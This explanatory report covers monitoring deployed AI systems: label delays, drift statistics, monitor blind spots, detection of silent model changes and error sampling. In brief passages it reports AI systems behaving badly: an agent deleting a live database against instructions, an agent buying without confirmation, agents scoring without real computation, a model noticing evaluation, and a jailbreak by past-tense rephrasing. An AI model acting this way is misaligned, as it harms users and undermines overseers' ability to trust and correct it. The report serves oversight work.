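# Monitoring AI systems in operation: outcomes, drift and the limits of a model's own explanations

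## What has to be verified, and what counts as evidence

Monitoring an AI system means measuring how it behaves once it is deployed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts any measurement as monitoring, continuous or occasional, as long as the system is in at least partial use. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for its use, such as a bank, a hospital or a shop with a chatbot on its website. Often someone else built the model.

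A predictive model takes in a record, such as a loan application or a card payment, and returns a score or a category. A chatbot writes text for a person to read. An AI agent uses a language model to choose actions and carry them out through other software, so it can edit files, issue refunds or update a database. With all three, the operator wants to know whether the system's decisions turned out right. The operator tends to find out late, or for only some decisions, and has to act on other evidence in the meantime.

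### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

Developers test their systems before release, often on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A good score is evidence that a system does well on those tasks under the test conditions, but ordinary use differs from both.

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in how inputs relate to outcomes. It is easy to notice but hard to interpret. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which customers will leave a website. An alarm goes off when its data show a sudden drop in visits from younger users. A marketing campaign may have drawn in older shoppers for a week, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have altered a data format upstream,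 and the visits never dropped at all. An engineer can't tell which of these happened from the alarm alone.

An AI system's outputs can also vary when the system and its task stay the same. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined public results from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line. It covered five agent configurations, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with five runs of each task, and treated the earliest run as the recorded result. In 68 of the 180 recorded passes, at least one of the other four runs failed. When a benchmark records only one run, a pass earns the same credit whether the agent passes that task one time in five or every time.

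In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a task in a fraction p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². The value is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and 0.36 for one that succeeds four times in five. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Consistency may be improving. In the two pairs of older and newer models that Sediqin and colleagues compared on Terminal-Bench, the newer model varied less, though the difference was within the margin of error.

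Some of this variation comes from the model's random choice of words. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines two other sources, ambiguous instructions and agents that choose a different plan each time. Ambiguity probably matters more in use than in testing, because customers write vaguer instructions than benchmark designers do.

Testers also cannot list in advance everything that users will ask, or how they will ask it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to bypass a model's safety training. It also describes a study of language models tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.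 In a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

Recent models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that an earlier Claude model often remarked that it was under evaluation when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested it. The remarks were so frequent that Apollo declined to treat its own results as reliable evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

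### From output to outcome

The running example is an invented insurer whose AI system decides 20,000 claims a month and gets 2% of them, or 400, wrong. Some of those errors come to light only on appeal, months later. The 2% is an assumption. A real insurer would have to estimate its error rate, and much of what follows concerns how well anyone can do that.

The 400 errors include both false positives and false negatives. Suppose the system is meant to flag claims that the insurer should not pay. A false positive is then a valid claim that the system flags, so a customer doesn't get money the insurer owes. A false negative is a claim that the system should have flagged but didn't, so the insurer pays when it should have refused. A customer whose claim is refused may appeal, but nobody appeals against a payment, so an insurer that counted only successful appeals would miss every false negative,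 however long it waited.

There are four things to check between the model's decision and its effect on a customer, and errors can enter at each: the output, the action, the recorded state and the outcome.

The output is what the model produces, for example "refuse, the policy lapsed on 3 March". The model may have misread the date, and a reader cannot tell from the sentence alone, because a wrong date would look just as plausible.

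The action is what happens because of the output. Suppose the model returns "refer to a person" and the payment software, which has no such category, treats the reply as a rejection. The customer then gets a rejection letter even though the model's output was fine. With agents, the action can cause most of the damage. Rabanser and colleagues list systems that failed in use after their makers had judged them capable: Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

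The recorded state is what the claims database holds afterwards. A payment instruction can time out after the software has marked the claim as paid. Anyone who audits the database will then count a payment the bank never sent.

The outcome is what happened in the world after the system's decision or action. The database can be accurate even when the result is wrong. For example, it can correctly record an insurer's refusal when the policy was in force all along.

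How far along this chain a check needs to go depends on the work. Terminal-Bench tests the final state of the computer and ignores what the agent wrote about it. That is nearly sufficient for many programming tasks, because the customer wanted a program that passes certain tests. For an insurance claim, checking the database would show only that the insurer carried out the decision, not whether the decision was right.

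### What the system did, why, and whether it worked

The insurer's log includes the entry "Refused claim because the policy had lapsed; resolved correctly." This entry contains three assertions, about what the system did, why it did it and whether the result was correct, and each needs different evidence.

For the first, the insurer can compare the line with records the model did not write, such as the bank's payment file or the copy of the letter in the outgoing post.

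It is harder to verify that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that actually produced the output. The policy may really have lapsed, but the model may have refused the claim because of the claimant's postcode. Reading the explanation can't show whether it is faithful, so someone has to experiment, for instance by changing the lapse date in a copy of the file to see whether the decision changes.

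Verifying the third claim requires ground truth, which is the established correct answer or outcome that people judge an output against. Here, the ground truth is a competent person's finding on what the policy covered.

Evidence for one of these does not carry over to the others. Sediqin and colleagues traced where agents got their answers on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks that scripts grade against experts' reference answers. An agent that writes down a plausible figure without computing it gets full credit if the figure matches. Among passing runs, the share with no traceable computation behind the answer ranged from 1 in 22 for Claude Opus 5 to 10 in 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A missing trace does not establish that the agent meant to cheat. But an operator who saw only the correct result would have had a poor idea of how the agent would do on the next case, where a plausible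 guess might be wrong.

Conversely, an insurer's system can log its actions accurately and give the true reason for a refusal, but the refusal can still be wrong because the reason was a bad one.

Independent verification uses evidence that does not come from the system being checked, and its errors are not tied to that system's errors. Asking the insurer's model whether it handled a claim properly fails the first condition. Failures of the second are easier to miss. If a human reviewer reads only the model's summary of the claim file, and the summary leaves out the renewal letter, the reviewer will make the same mistake as the model. A second AI model can also share the first one's weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends as much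 on what the checker looked at as on who the checker was.

### Waiting for ground truth

Machine-learning researchers call the ground truth for a case its label. The label delay is the time between a decision and when its label arrives. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this interval the blind period. Its length varies greatly between fields.

Card fraud comes to light relatively quickly because cardholders usually notice and report a charge they did not make within days or weeks, but some reports take months. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from the payments company Ant International for transactions made in April and May 2026. About 66% of the fraud reports and fraud-related chargebacks (payments that the bank reverses after a dispute) had arrived within 30 days, 86% within 60, 94% within 90 and 99% within 135. These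 are percentages of the reports received by 26 October, so any later ones would lower them.

Most of the wait for a loan's outcome comes from the definition of default. *PDx* (2025), a study of digital lending, counts a borrower as in default who falls 90 days behind within 12 months of the loan's start. A loan from December 2018 therefore had no final label until December 2019. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) also uses a 12-month window, in line with banking rules, for data from the Danish lender Nykredit. If the lender instead waits for the loan to run its full term, the delay grows to between 12 and 36 months, the range that *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives for credit scoring. An operator can shorten the delay by choosing an earlier cut-off, but will then miss everyone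 who defaults after it.

Measuring the outcomes of AI in medicine can take years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast-cancer screening with or without AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled round. The trial had to wait for these diagnoses, and its results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined.

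Solozobov puts the delay for insurance claims at months to years. If appeals at the invented insurer took six months, the system would decide another 120,000 claims, 2,400 of them wrongly, before the insurer had complete results for the first month.

Some labels never arrive. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, give two conditions for a label to be available. If the system decides case k at time k and the label takes a further time Δ to arrive, the operator can use that label at time t only if k + Δ ≤ t and A = 1, where A is 1 if anybody ever supplies a label for the case and 0 if nobody does. Waiting long enough satisfies the first condition but not the second. The system's own decisions often set A to 0. For example, a lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

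The labels available so far give a fair, though outdated, picture of performance only if delays are unrelated to the decision and the result. Otherwise the picture is biased. In fraud detection, for example, one complaint can expose a fraudulent payment the next day, while a genuine payment counts as genuine only after enough time has passed without a complaint. Early labels will therefore contain too high a share of fraud. Prati and de Faria point out that checking a random sample of all cases avoids this bias, because the system's decisions no longer affect which cases are checked.

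Until labels arrive, operators watch proxies, which are quantities used in place of the outcome because they are available sooner or cost less to collect. The insurer might track the share of claims it refuses, the number of complaints, or the mix of incoming claims. It might also count overrides, which are human decisions that replace or reject the system's output. Overrides are available the same day, but they show only that a human disagreed with the system, and the human may be wrong.

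Leest and colleagues separate monitoring that checks whether conditions still match the developers' assumptions from monitoring that checks whether the system achieves its purpose. Many proxies belong to the first kind, and they can look normal even when the system would fail the second kind of check, if anyone could run it. Solozobov gives the example of fraudsters who change their methods while keeping their transactions statistically ordinary. Every check on the inputs passes, but the model catches less fraud. Something similar could happen at the insurer without an adversary. Its refusal rate could stay level from one month to the next while wrong decisions rose from 400 to 800, if the system paid one more invalid claim for each additional valid claim it refused.

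## What drift measures can and cannot show in theory

Some failures change nothing that an operator can measure before labels arrive, as with the insurer whose refusal rate stayed level while its errors doubled. Basic probability can be used to identify these failures.

### The ways data can change

Let X stand for everything the model receives about a case, and Y for the ground truth. P(X) describes how common each kind of case is. P(Y|X) gives the chance of each outcome for a case of a given kind. Multiplying the two gives the joint distribution, which describes how often each input occurs together with each outcome:

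P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

If the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes, then P(X), P(Y|X) or both must have changed. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a retirement home might open near a hospital that uses a model to predict heart attacks. More of the hospital's patients would then be over 80, but an 80-year-old with a given medical history would have the same risk as before.

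In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, so the correct answer for the same input changes. After interest rates rise, a lender may receive applications with the same incomes and debts as last year, but more of these borrowers will default.

Label shift comes from splitting the joint distribution the other way:

P(X, Y) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

In label shift, the frequency of outcomes, P(Y), changes, while the inputs typical of each outcome, P(X|Y), stay the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of flu, which becomes more or less common with the seasons. In a hypothetical clinic, 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. In autumn, 20 of every 100 patients have flu, so 24 have a fever (16 with flu and 8 without). In winter, 40 have flu, so 38 have a fever (32 with flu and 6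 without). The share of feverish patients who have flu rises from 67% to 84%. Label shift therefore changes P(Y|X) as well, and usually also the distribution of inputs, P(X).

The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls a change in P(X) virtual drift and a change in P(Y|X) real drift. Both can happen at once, which *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls mixture drift. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that seems to fit. A credit model treats more than two credit enquiries in the last two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender then checks everybody's credit for marketing, which adds one enquiry to every file. Both the inputs and the risk they indicate have changed, because someone with three enquiries is now no riskier than someone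 with two used to be.

### Measuring a change in the inputs

Banks mostly use the population stability index. When developers build the model, they divide a variable, or the model's own score, into bands and record the share of cases in each band, e. Later the operator works out the share of current cases in each band, a, and adds up one term per band:

index = sum of (a − e) ln(a/e)

Suppose a lender's applicants used to be split evenly between a lower and a higher income band, and the split is now 70/30.

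| Band | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.336 | 0.067 |
| Higher income | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Total | | | | | 0.169 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another. The result is about 0.17, below the 0.2 that Solozobov describes as the usual alarm level in financial services. The lender would get no alarm, even though the lower band's share has grown by 20 percentage points.

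The 0.2 alarm level has a weak basis. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the population stability index to a 1994 work by Lewis, who proposed no action below 0.10, an investigation between 0.10 and 0.25, and possibly a new model above 0.25. The 0.2 level seems to be a stricter variant of the upper figure. Current software uses it too. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* treats 0.1 as a moderate difference and 0.2 as a severe one. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that practitioners use such levels without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

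Those rates depend heavily on the number of cases and bands. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a population that had not changed. With 50 cases in 10 bands, the index still reached 0.25 in 24% of trials. With 5 bands it did so in 2%, and with 500 cases it practically never did. They then simulated a real shift with a true index of 0.1. With 10 bands, the index reached 0.25 in 55% of trials with 50 cases, and in 0.03% of trials with 500. The result for the larger sample is correct, since the true value is below 0.25, but the same shift would often lead a small lender to rebuild its model and would almost never lead a large lender to do so.

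If nothing has changed and the sample is large, the index multiplied by the number of cases follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bands. For the insurer's 20,000 monthly claims in 10 bands, chance alone would push the index above about 0.00085 in one month out of 20. An alarm level of 0.2 is more than 200 times higher, so the insurer could miss shifts far too large to be due to chance. The index also becomes infinite if a band has cases in one period and none in the other, a practical flaw that du Pisanie and colleagues describe.

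The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance needs no bands. For every value of a variable, the operator compares the shares of old and new cases at or below that value. The distance is the largest gap between the two shares. In the income example it is 0.20, because the share in the lower band went from 50% to 70%. The measure works only for values that have an order, so it suits income but not whether a customer applied online, by phone or in a branch.

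Operators often turn this distance into a significance test, which causes the opposite problem to a fixed alarm level. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a customer base of 100,000 moves from 50% men to 50.5%. A change that large would occur by chance only 0.15% of the time, so the population fails the test for stability, though few lenders would care about the change. The population stability index for the same change is 0.0001.

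Both measures take one variable at a time, so they would miss it if an insurer's young customers started making the large claims that older customers used to make, while the overall spread of ages and of claim sizes stayed the same. Maximum mean discrepancy can detect this change because it compares whole records. It requires a rule, called a kernel, that scores how similar two cases are. The operator averages the similarity over pairs of old cases, pairs of new cases, and mixed pairs of one old and one new case. If the mixed pairs are less similar on average than the others, this suggests that the data have changed. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the operator can pool the old and new cases, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a gap at least as large. Dolin and colleagues recommend the method for data with many variables, but the result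 depends on choosing a suitable kernel, and more variables require larger samples.

A monitor that reduces each case to a single score can miss even a complete change of inputs. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) studies monitors that score how unusual each new case is and accumulate evidence when the scores stop looking random. These monitors cannot detect a shift that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. In a demonstration, Hallberg Szabadváry replaced images of handwritten digits with images of letters whose scores matched those of the digits. The monitor could not detect the change, although every input was of a new kind. Hallberg Szabadváry's *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that a very large shift in simple numerical data can also go undetected. A designer can close this gap by building the score to distinguish the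 old data from one particular new distribution, but that requires knowing in advance what the change will be.

### Changed data and worse performance

Dolin and colleagues distinguish between testing whether the data have changed and testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount. In each hypothesis test, the operator keeps a default assumption unless the evidence against it is strong enough. Here p₀ and p₁ are the distributions of the data before and after release, M₀ and M₁ are the corresponding values of a performance measure such as accuracy, and τ is the largest acceptable fall in performance.

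- Data-change test: the default is p₀ = p₁, and the alternative is p₀ ≠ p₁.
- Performance test: the default is M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, and the alternative is M₀ − M₁ > τ.

The data-change test can run on inputs alone, but the performance test needs labels from both periods because calculating accuracy requires the correct answers.

The insurer's population stability index and error rate can give opposite results. Suppose 75% of its claims are simple, with an error rate of 1%, and 25% are complex, with an error rate of 5%, so the overall error rate is 2%. One month, the mix moves to 95% simple and 5% complex. The index is 0.37, far above the alarm level, but the error rate falls to 1.2%. In another month, the mix is 65% simple and 35% complex. The index is only 0.05, but the error rate rises to 2.4%, which is too much if the insurer tolerates a rise of only 0.3 percentage points. The model's accuracy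 on each type of claim did not change in either month. The index measures how far the mix has moved, while the error rate also depends on whether it has moved towards cases the model handles badly.

The performance test can also miss problems because it relies on an average. If the insurer's model gets worse on flood claims and better on thefts, overall accuracy may not change. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose another test that marks every labelled decision as right or wrong and checks whether the joint pattern of inputs and marks has changed. This test can detect a problem confined to one group of patients, but it also requires labels.

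### Why inputs cannot reveal pure concept drift

No monitor that works without labels can detect a change in P(Y|X) if P(X) stays the same. The proof takes four steps.

1. A monitor without labels computes some number T from a batch of inputs and raises an alarm when T passes a set level. T can be any of the measures above, or one that nobody has invented yet.
2. Since T depends only on the inputs, how often it takes each value depends only on how the inputs are distributed.
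3. That distribution is the same after the drift as before, so T takes each value just as often as before.
4. The monitor therefore raises alarms exactly as often after the drift as it did before, when every alarm was false.

Suppose the insurer's policies lapse 14 days after a missed payment, until a court extends the period to 30 days. Every month, the model refuses all 400 claims for losses between day 15 and day 30. The ruling makes these previously correct refusals wrong, which raises the insurer's monthly errors from 400 to 800. It does not change the customers, their claims or the model's decisions, so every input measure and the refusal rate stay within their usual monthly variation.

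The proof also covers a fixed model's scores, decisions and stated confidence, because the model derives all of them from the inputs. In the credit-scoring experiment in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, the proxies did not change at all when only the outcomes changed. The proof guarantees this result, so it is more a check of the software than a discovery. The same paper suggests that disagreement between models can expose concept drift. The proof rules this out for two fixed models that receive the same inputs, because their rate of disagreement also depends only on the inputs. Disagreement helps if one of the models has learned from more recent labels.

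Operators can sometimes detect concept drift despite the proof, because its assumptions do not always hold. Concept drift often brings some change in the inputs. For example, more customers with late payments may file claims once news of the ruling spreads. X also includes only what the system records, so an operator that starts to record more may see a change that was previously hidden. Complaints and overrides can also help, because the people behind them may know something about the true outcome. The insurer can also learn of the ruling from its lawyers.

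Concept drift does not always make a model worse. A ruling that makes some of its correct refusals wrong could also make some of its wrong refusals correct. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* calls the link between real drift and a model's losses rather vague for this kind of reason.

Even when the inputs change, they don't determine how well the model is doing. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without assumptions about the model, an operator can work out accuracy from old labelled data and new unlabelled data only if the operator's assumptions about the shift leave one possible relationship between inputs and labels, P(Y|X). It also shows that covariate shift and label shift can produce the same distribution of inputs but different error rates.

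The flu clinic's model diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a fever, and in autumn it is wrong about 12 patients in 100. One month, the share of patients with a fever rises from 24% to 38%. The rise has at least three possible causes.

| Why 38 of every 100 patients have a fever | Fever without flu | Flu without fever | Errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu is twice as common (label shift) | 6 | 8 | 14 |
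| Another clinic now refers its feverish patients, who have flu as often as feverish patients did before (covariate shift) | 12.7 | 3.3 | 16 |
| A different virus is causing fevers (concept drift and changed inputs) | 22 | 4 | 26 |

An input monitor would show the same thing in all three cases. To tell them apart, the clinic needs other information, such as the results of a few laboratory tests.

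### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

Many predictive models attach a probability to each answer. Confidence-based performance estimation uses these probabilities to estimate accuracy before any labels arrive. It requires calibration, meaning that the probabilities match how often the model is right. Of the answers a calibrated model gives with 90% confidence, 90% are correct.

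If a model is calibrated, its accuracy equals its mean confidence. Let S be the model's confidence in an answer, and let A = 1 if the answer is correct. Calibration means that P(A = 1 | S) = S, and averaging both sides over all cases gives P(A = 1) = E[S]. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves this equality separately for each answer a classifier can give. An operator can therefore estimate how many refusals are wrong, as well as how many decisions are wrong overall.

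Suppose the insurer's model decides 16,000 claims with 99.5% confidence, 3,000 with 96% and 1,000 with 80%. The expected numbers of errors are 80, 120 and 200, for the usual total of 400. The next month's claims are harder, and the model decides 14,000, 4,000 and 2,000 at those confidence levels. The estimate rises to 70 + 160 + 400 = 630 errors. If the model is still calibrated, the insurer has learned within a month that its error rate has risen from 2% to about 3.2%, which it could not have learned from the population stability index.

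After the court ruling, however, the method fails. The claims are the same as before, so the model's confidence is the same and the estimate stays at 400 errors, although the true figure is now 800. If the affected claims were all among those decided with 99.5% confidence, the model is now correct on 97% of that group, but this can be detected only with labels. Confidence-based estimation assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, and concept drift is a change in that relation.

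Researchers who work on these methods acknowledge the problem. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) used the technique to estimate how well a classifier sorts objects in the sky, and lists calibrated scores and the absence of concept drift as its main assumptions. The method estimates only the effect of a changed population, so it may understate a fall in performance. Solozobov adds that the error usually makes the model look better than it is, and that this happens when the operator most needs an accurate figure.

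Calibration can also fail under covariate shift. For example, half of the insurer's 80%-confidence decisions might concern floods, where the model is right 70% of the time, and half thefts, where it is right 90% of the time. Together, these decisions are calibrated because 80% of them are right. If most of them concern floods after a wet winter, accuracy falls towards 70%, but the model still reports 80% confidence. Garg and colleagues note that deep learning models calibrated on old data are rarely calibrated on new kinds of data.

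Their alternative uses confidence only to rank cases. The operator sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old labelled cases below it equals the model's known error rate. The share of new cases below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate on new cases. For example, if the known error rate is 2% and 3.5% of new cases fall below the threshold, the estimate is 3.5%. In their experiments, mostly with images, these estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But this method would also miss the effect of the court ruling, because the ruling doesn't change the model's confidence about anyone.

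### Drift in language models

A chatbot's input is the user's prompt plus anything the operator adds, such as retrieved documents or a system prompt (instructions included in every conversation). Its output is text, which often has no single correct answer to serve as a label. Dolin and colleagues leave generative models out of their framework and mention drifting prompts and random variation in outputs among the extra difficulties these models pose.

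An operator can still apply the same measures to quantities it extracts from conversations. It can track the length, language and mix of topics of prompts, as well as the length of replies and the share that are refusals. For an agent, it can also track which tools the agent calls, how often, and how many calls fail. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance works for lengths because they have an order. The population stability index works for categories with no order, such as the choice of tool. Maximum mean discrepancy can compare the texts themselves if the operator has a way to score how similar two texts are.

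Fixed alarm levels are especially unsuitable for rare events. Suppose a shop's chatbot goes from refusing 4% of requests to refusing 8%. The population stability index is 0.03, which both Lewis and Minitab would place in the lowest category. But with 20,000 conversations a month, refusals have risen from 800 to 1,600, an increase that chance could not plausibly explain. The shop would do better to track the refusal rate directly.

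More refusals could mean that customers are asking for different things or that somebody has changed the system. The insurer's model stayed fixed in the examples above, but an operator that rents a language model from a provider often cannot count on this. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes that a deployed model may undergo, including further training, a new system prompt, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save money. Any of these can change the replies even when the users and the world stay the same. In three incidents in 2025, users of X received a version of xAI's chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

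Unlike pure concept drift, a change to the system can be detectable without labels. The operator can send the same test prompts at regular intervals. Because the inputs stay constant, any change in the distribution of replies must come from the system. A difference between single replies proves little, since a language model's output is partly random.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reduced this idea to a very cheap test. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. The probabilities vary a little between identical requests, because of differences in hardware and in the other requests that the provider processes at the same time, so the test averages each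 token's log probability over repeated requests and compares the averages from two periods.

The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It ranked an altered model above an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for a test based on 100 algebra questions, though the margins of error overlap. At GPT-4.1's prices, running the method hourly for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra test.

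The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints from 7 of the 10 providers. Nobody confirmed any of them. When asked, two providers did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. False alarms probably account for few of the 37, because the researchers set a high threshold for reporting a change. Thirty-four of the suspected changes were in models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable.

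The method requires token probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. Because it tests a single token, it can miss a setting that shortens replies without changing how they begin. It also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. Requests sent straight to the provider bypass the operator's system prompt and tools, so the operator should also run test prompts through its full application.

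*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with providers that return only text and may secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. Unexpected replies are not enough to show substitution, because honest providers also differ in their settings, such as how much randomness they allow and which system prompt they add by default. The method relies on a difference in pattern, since settings tend to shift all the replies together, while occasional substitution produces individual replies that would be unusual for the advertised model.

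Fixed test prompts and live conversations are most useful together. Suppose refusals double in the live conversations of the shop's chatbot. If the chatbot answers its test prompts as before, and those include some it might refuse, the customers' requests have probably changed. If refusals rise on the test prompts too, the shop should look for a change in the model, the system prompt or the settings. In either case, somebody has to read some of the refused requests to find out whether the chatbot was right to refuse them.

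## Estimating error rates by checking a sample of cases

After the court ruling, the insurer's errors doubled, but none of its input measures could reveal this. A claims expert who read a few hundred recent decisions would notice, because the expert would look up what each policy covered. The expert could work out the correct decision without waiting for appeals, since the policy, the claim and the law all exist on the day of the decision. A lender can only check loans that are old enough to have an outcome.

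### Why the sample has to be random

Suppose the insurer picks 400 of the month's 20,000 claims at random, and an expert finds that 8 of the decisions, or 2%, were wrong. The insurer can then estimate that about 2% of the decisions on the 19,600 unread claims were wrong too. Every claim had the same 1-in-50 chance of selection whether or not its decision was wrong, so on average the sample contains the same proportion of errors as the whole month. This holds for any model and any kind of drift, even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated or last year's patterns no longer apply.

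A different draw would have given a slightly different figure. For a sample of n cases with error rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 0.7 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 1.4 points either way. The insurer can therefore put its error rate between roughly 0.6% and 3.4%, which means anything from 126 to 674 wrong decisions a month. (This formula is crude when errors are few. The Wilson interval, which suits small proportions better, runs from 1.0% to 3.9%.)

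The margin of error depends on how many cases the expert checks and hardly at all on the total number of cases. An insurer with 20 million claims would get the same margin of 1.4 points from 400 checks. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks, or 1,600 in this case.

Sending the expert only the cases that look doubtful gives a misleading estimate of the overall error rate. The insurer's model decided 16,000 claims with 99.5% confidence, 3,000 with 96% and 1,000 with 80%, and made 80, 120 and 200 errors in those groups. An expert who read only the 1,000 least confident decisions would find an error rate of 20%, ten times the true rate, and would miss half of the errors. Dividing by ten would correct the estimate only while the relation between the groups' error rates stayed the same. If the ruling's 400 new errors all fell among the most confident decisions, the expert would still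 find 20%. Appeals are also an unrepresentative sample, since customers appeal when they know they can and think it worth the trouble.

Doubtful cases are still useful for finding faults to fix. OpenAI built some of its mental-health tests around conversations that its existing models had not yet handled well, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average use.

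### How many cases to check

If the expert finds no errors, the margin formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. The chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for the error rate p gives approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A sample of 300 cases with no errors therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. For the insurer, that could still mean up to about 200 wrong decisions a month.

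Drug safety researchers often use the rule to decide what they can conclude from a trial in which nobody had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. It also raises the question of how thorough the search for side effects was, which applies equally to an expert who found no errors after two minutes with each file. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* adds that the limit can be far above the true rate, so a high limit from a small sample with no errors means only that the evidence of safety is weak, not that the system is dangerous.

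Detecting a change between two months takes more cases than estimating one month's rate, because both figures are uncertain. The insurer has to choose how often it will accept a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level, usually 5%) and how often it wants to detect a real change of a given size (the power, often 80%). The number of cases to check in each month is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

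The insurer needs to check about 1,140 cases a month to tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one. If it checked 400 a month, it would detect that doubling only 38% of the time. Telling 2% from 2.4% would take about 21,000 cases, more than the insurer decides in a month.

### Spending a fixed budget better

An operator can get more from the same number of checks by dividing the cases into groups, called strata, and sampling each at a different rate. The insurer might use the model's confidence to form the groups and check 200, 100 and 100 claims in them. With a typical draw, the result would be:

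| Model's confidence | Claims | Checked | Claims per checked claim | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 16,000 | 200 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| 96% | 3,000 | 100 | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 20,000 | 400 | | 25 | 400 |

The expert found errors in 25 of 400 claims, or 6.25%, but that figure is too high because the insurer deliberately checked more of the doubtful claims. To correct for this, each error counts for as many claims as the checked claim stood for. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) calls this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator:

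estimated error rate = (1/N) × sum of zᵢ/πᵢ

Here N is the total number of cases, zᵢ is 1 if the decision in checked case i was wrong and 0 if it was right, and πᵢ is the chance that case i was selected. The sum is 80 + 120 + 200 = 400 errors, and dividing by 20,000 gives 2%.

The margin comes from adding up the uncertainty in each group. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) weights each group's variance by the square of its share of all cases. For the insurer, the margin falls from 1.4 points to about 1.0. A simple random sample would need nearly 700 checks to achieve the same margin. Most of the gain comes from checking the groups at different rates, since checking 2% of every group would have given a margin of 1.3 points.

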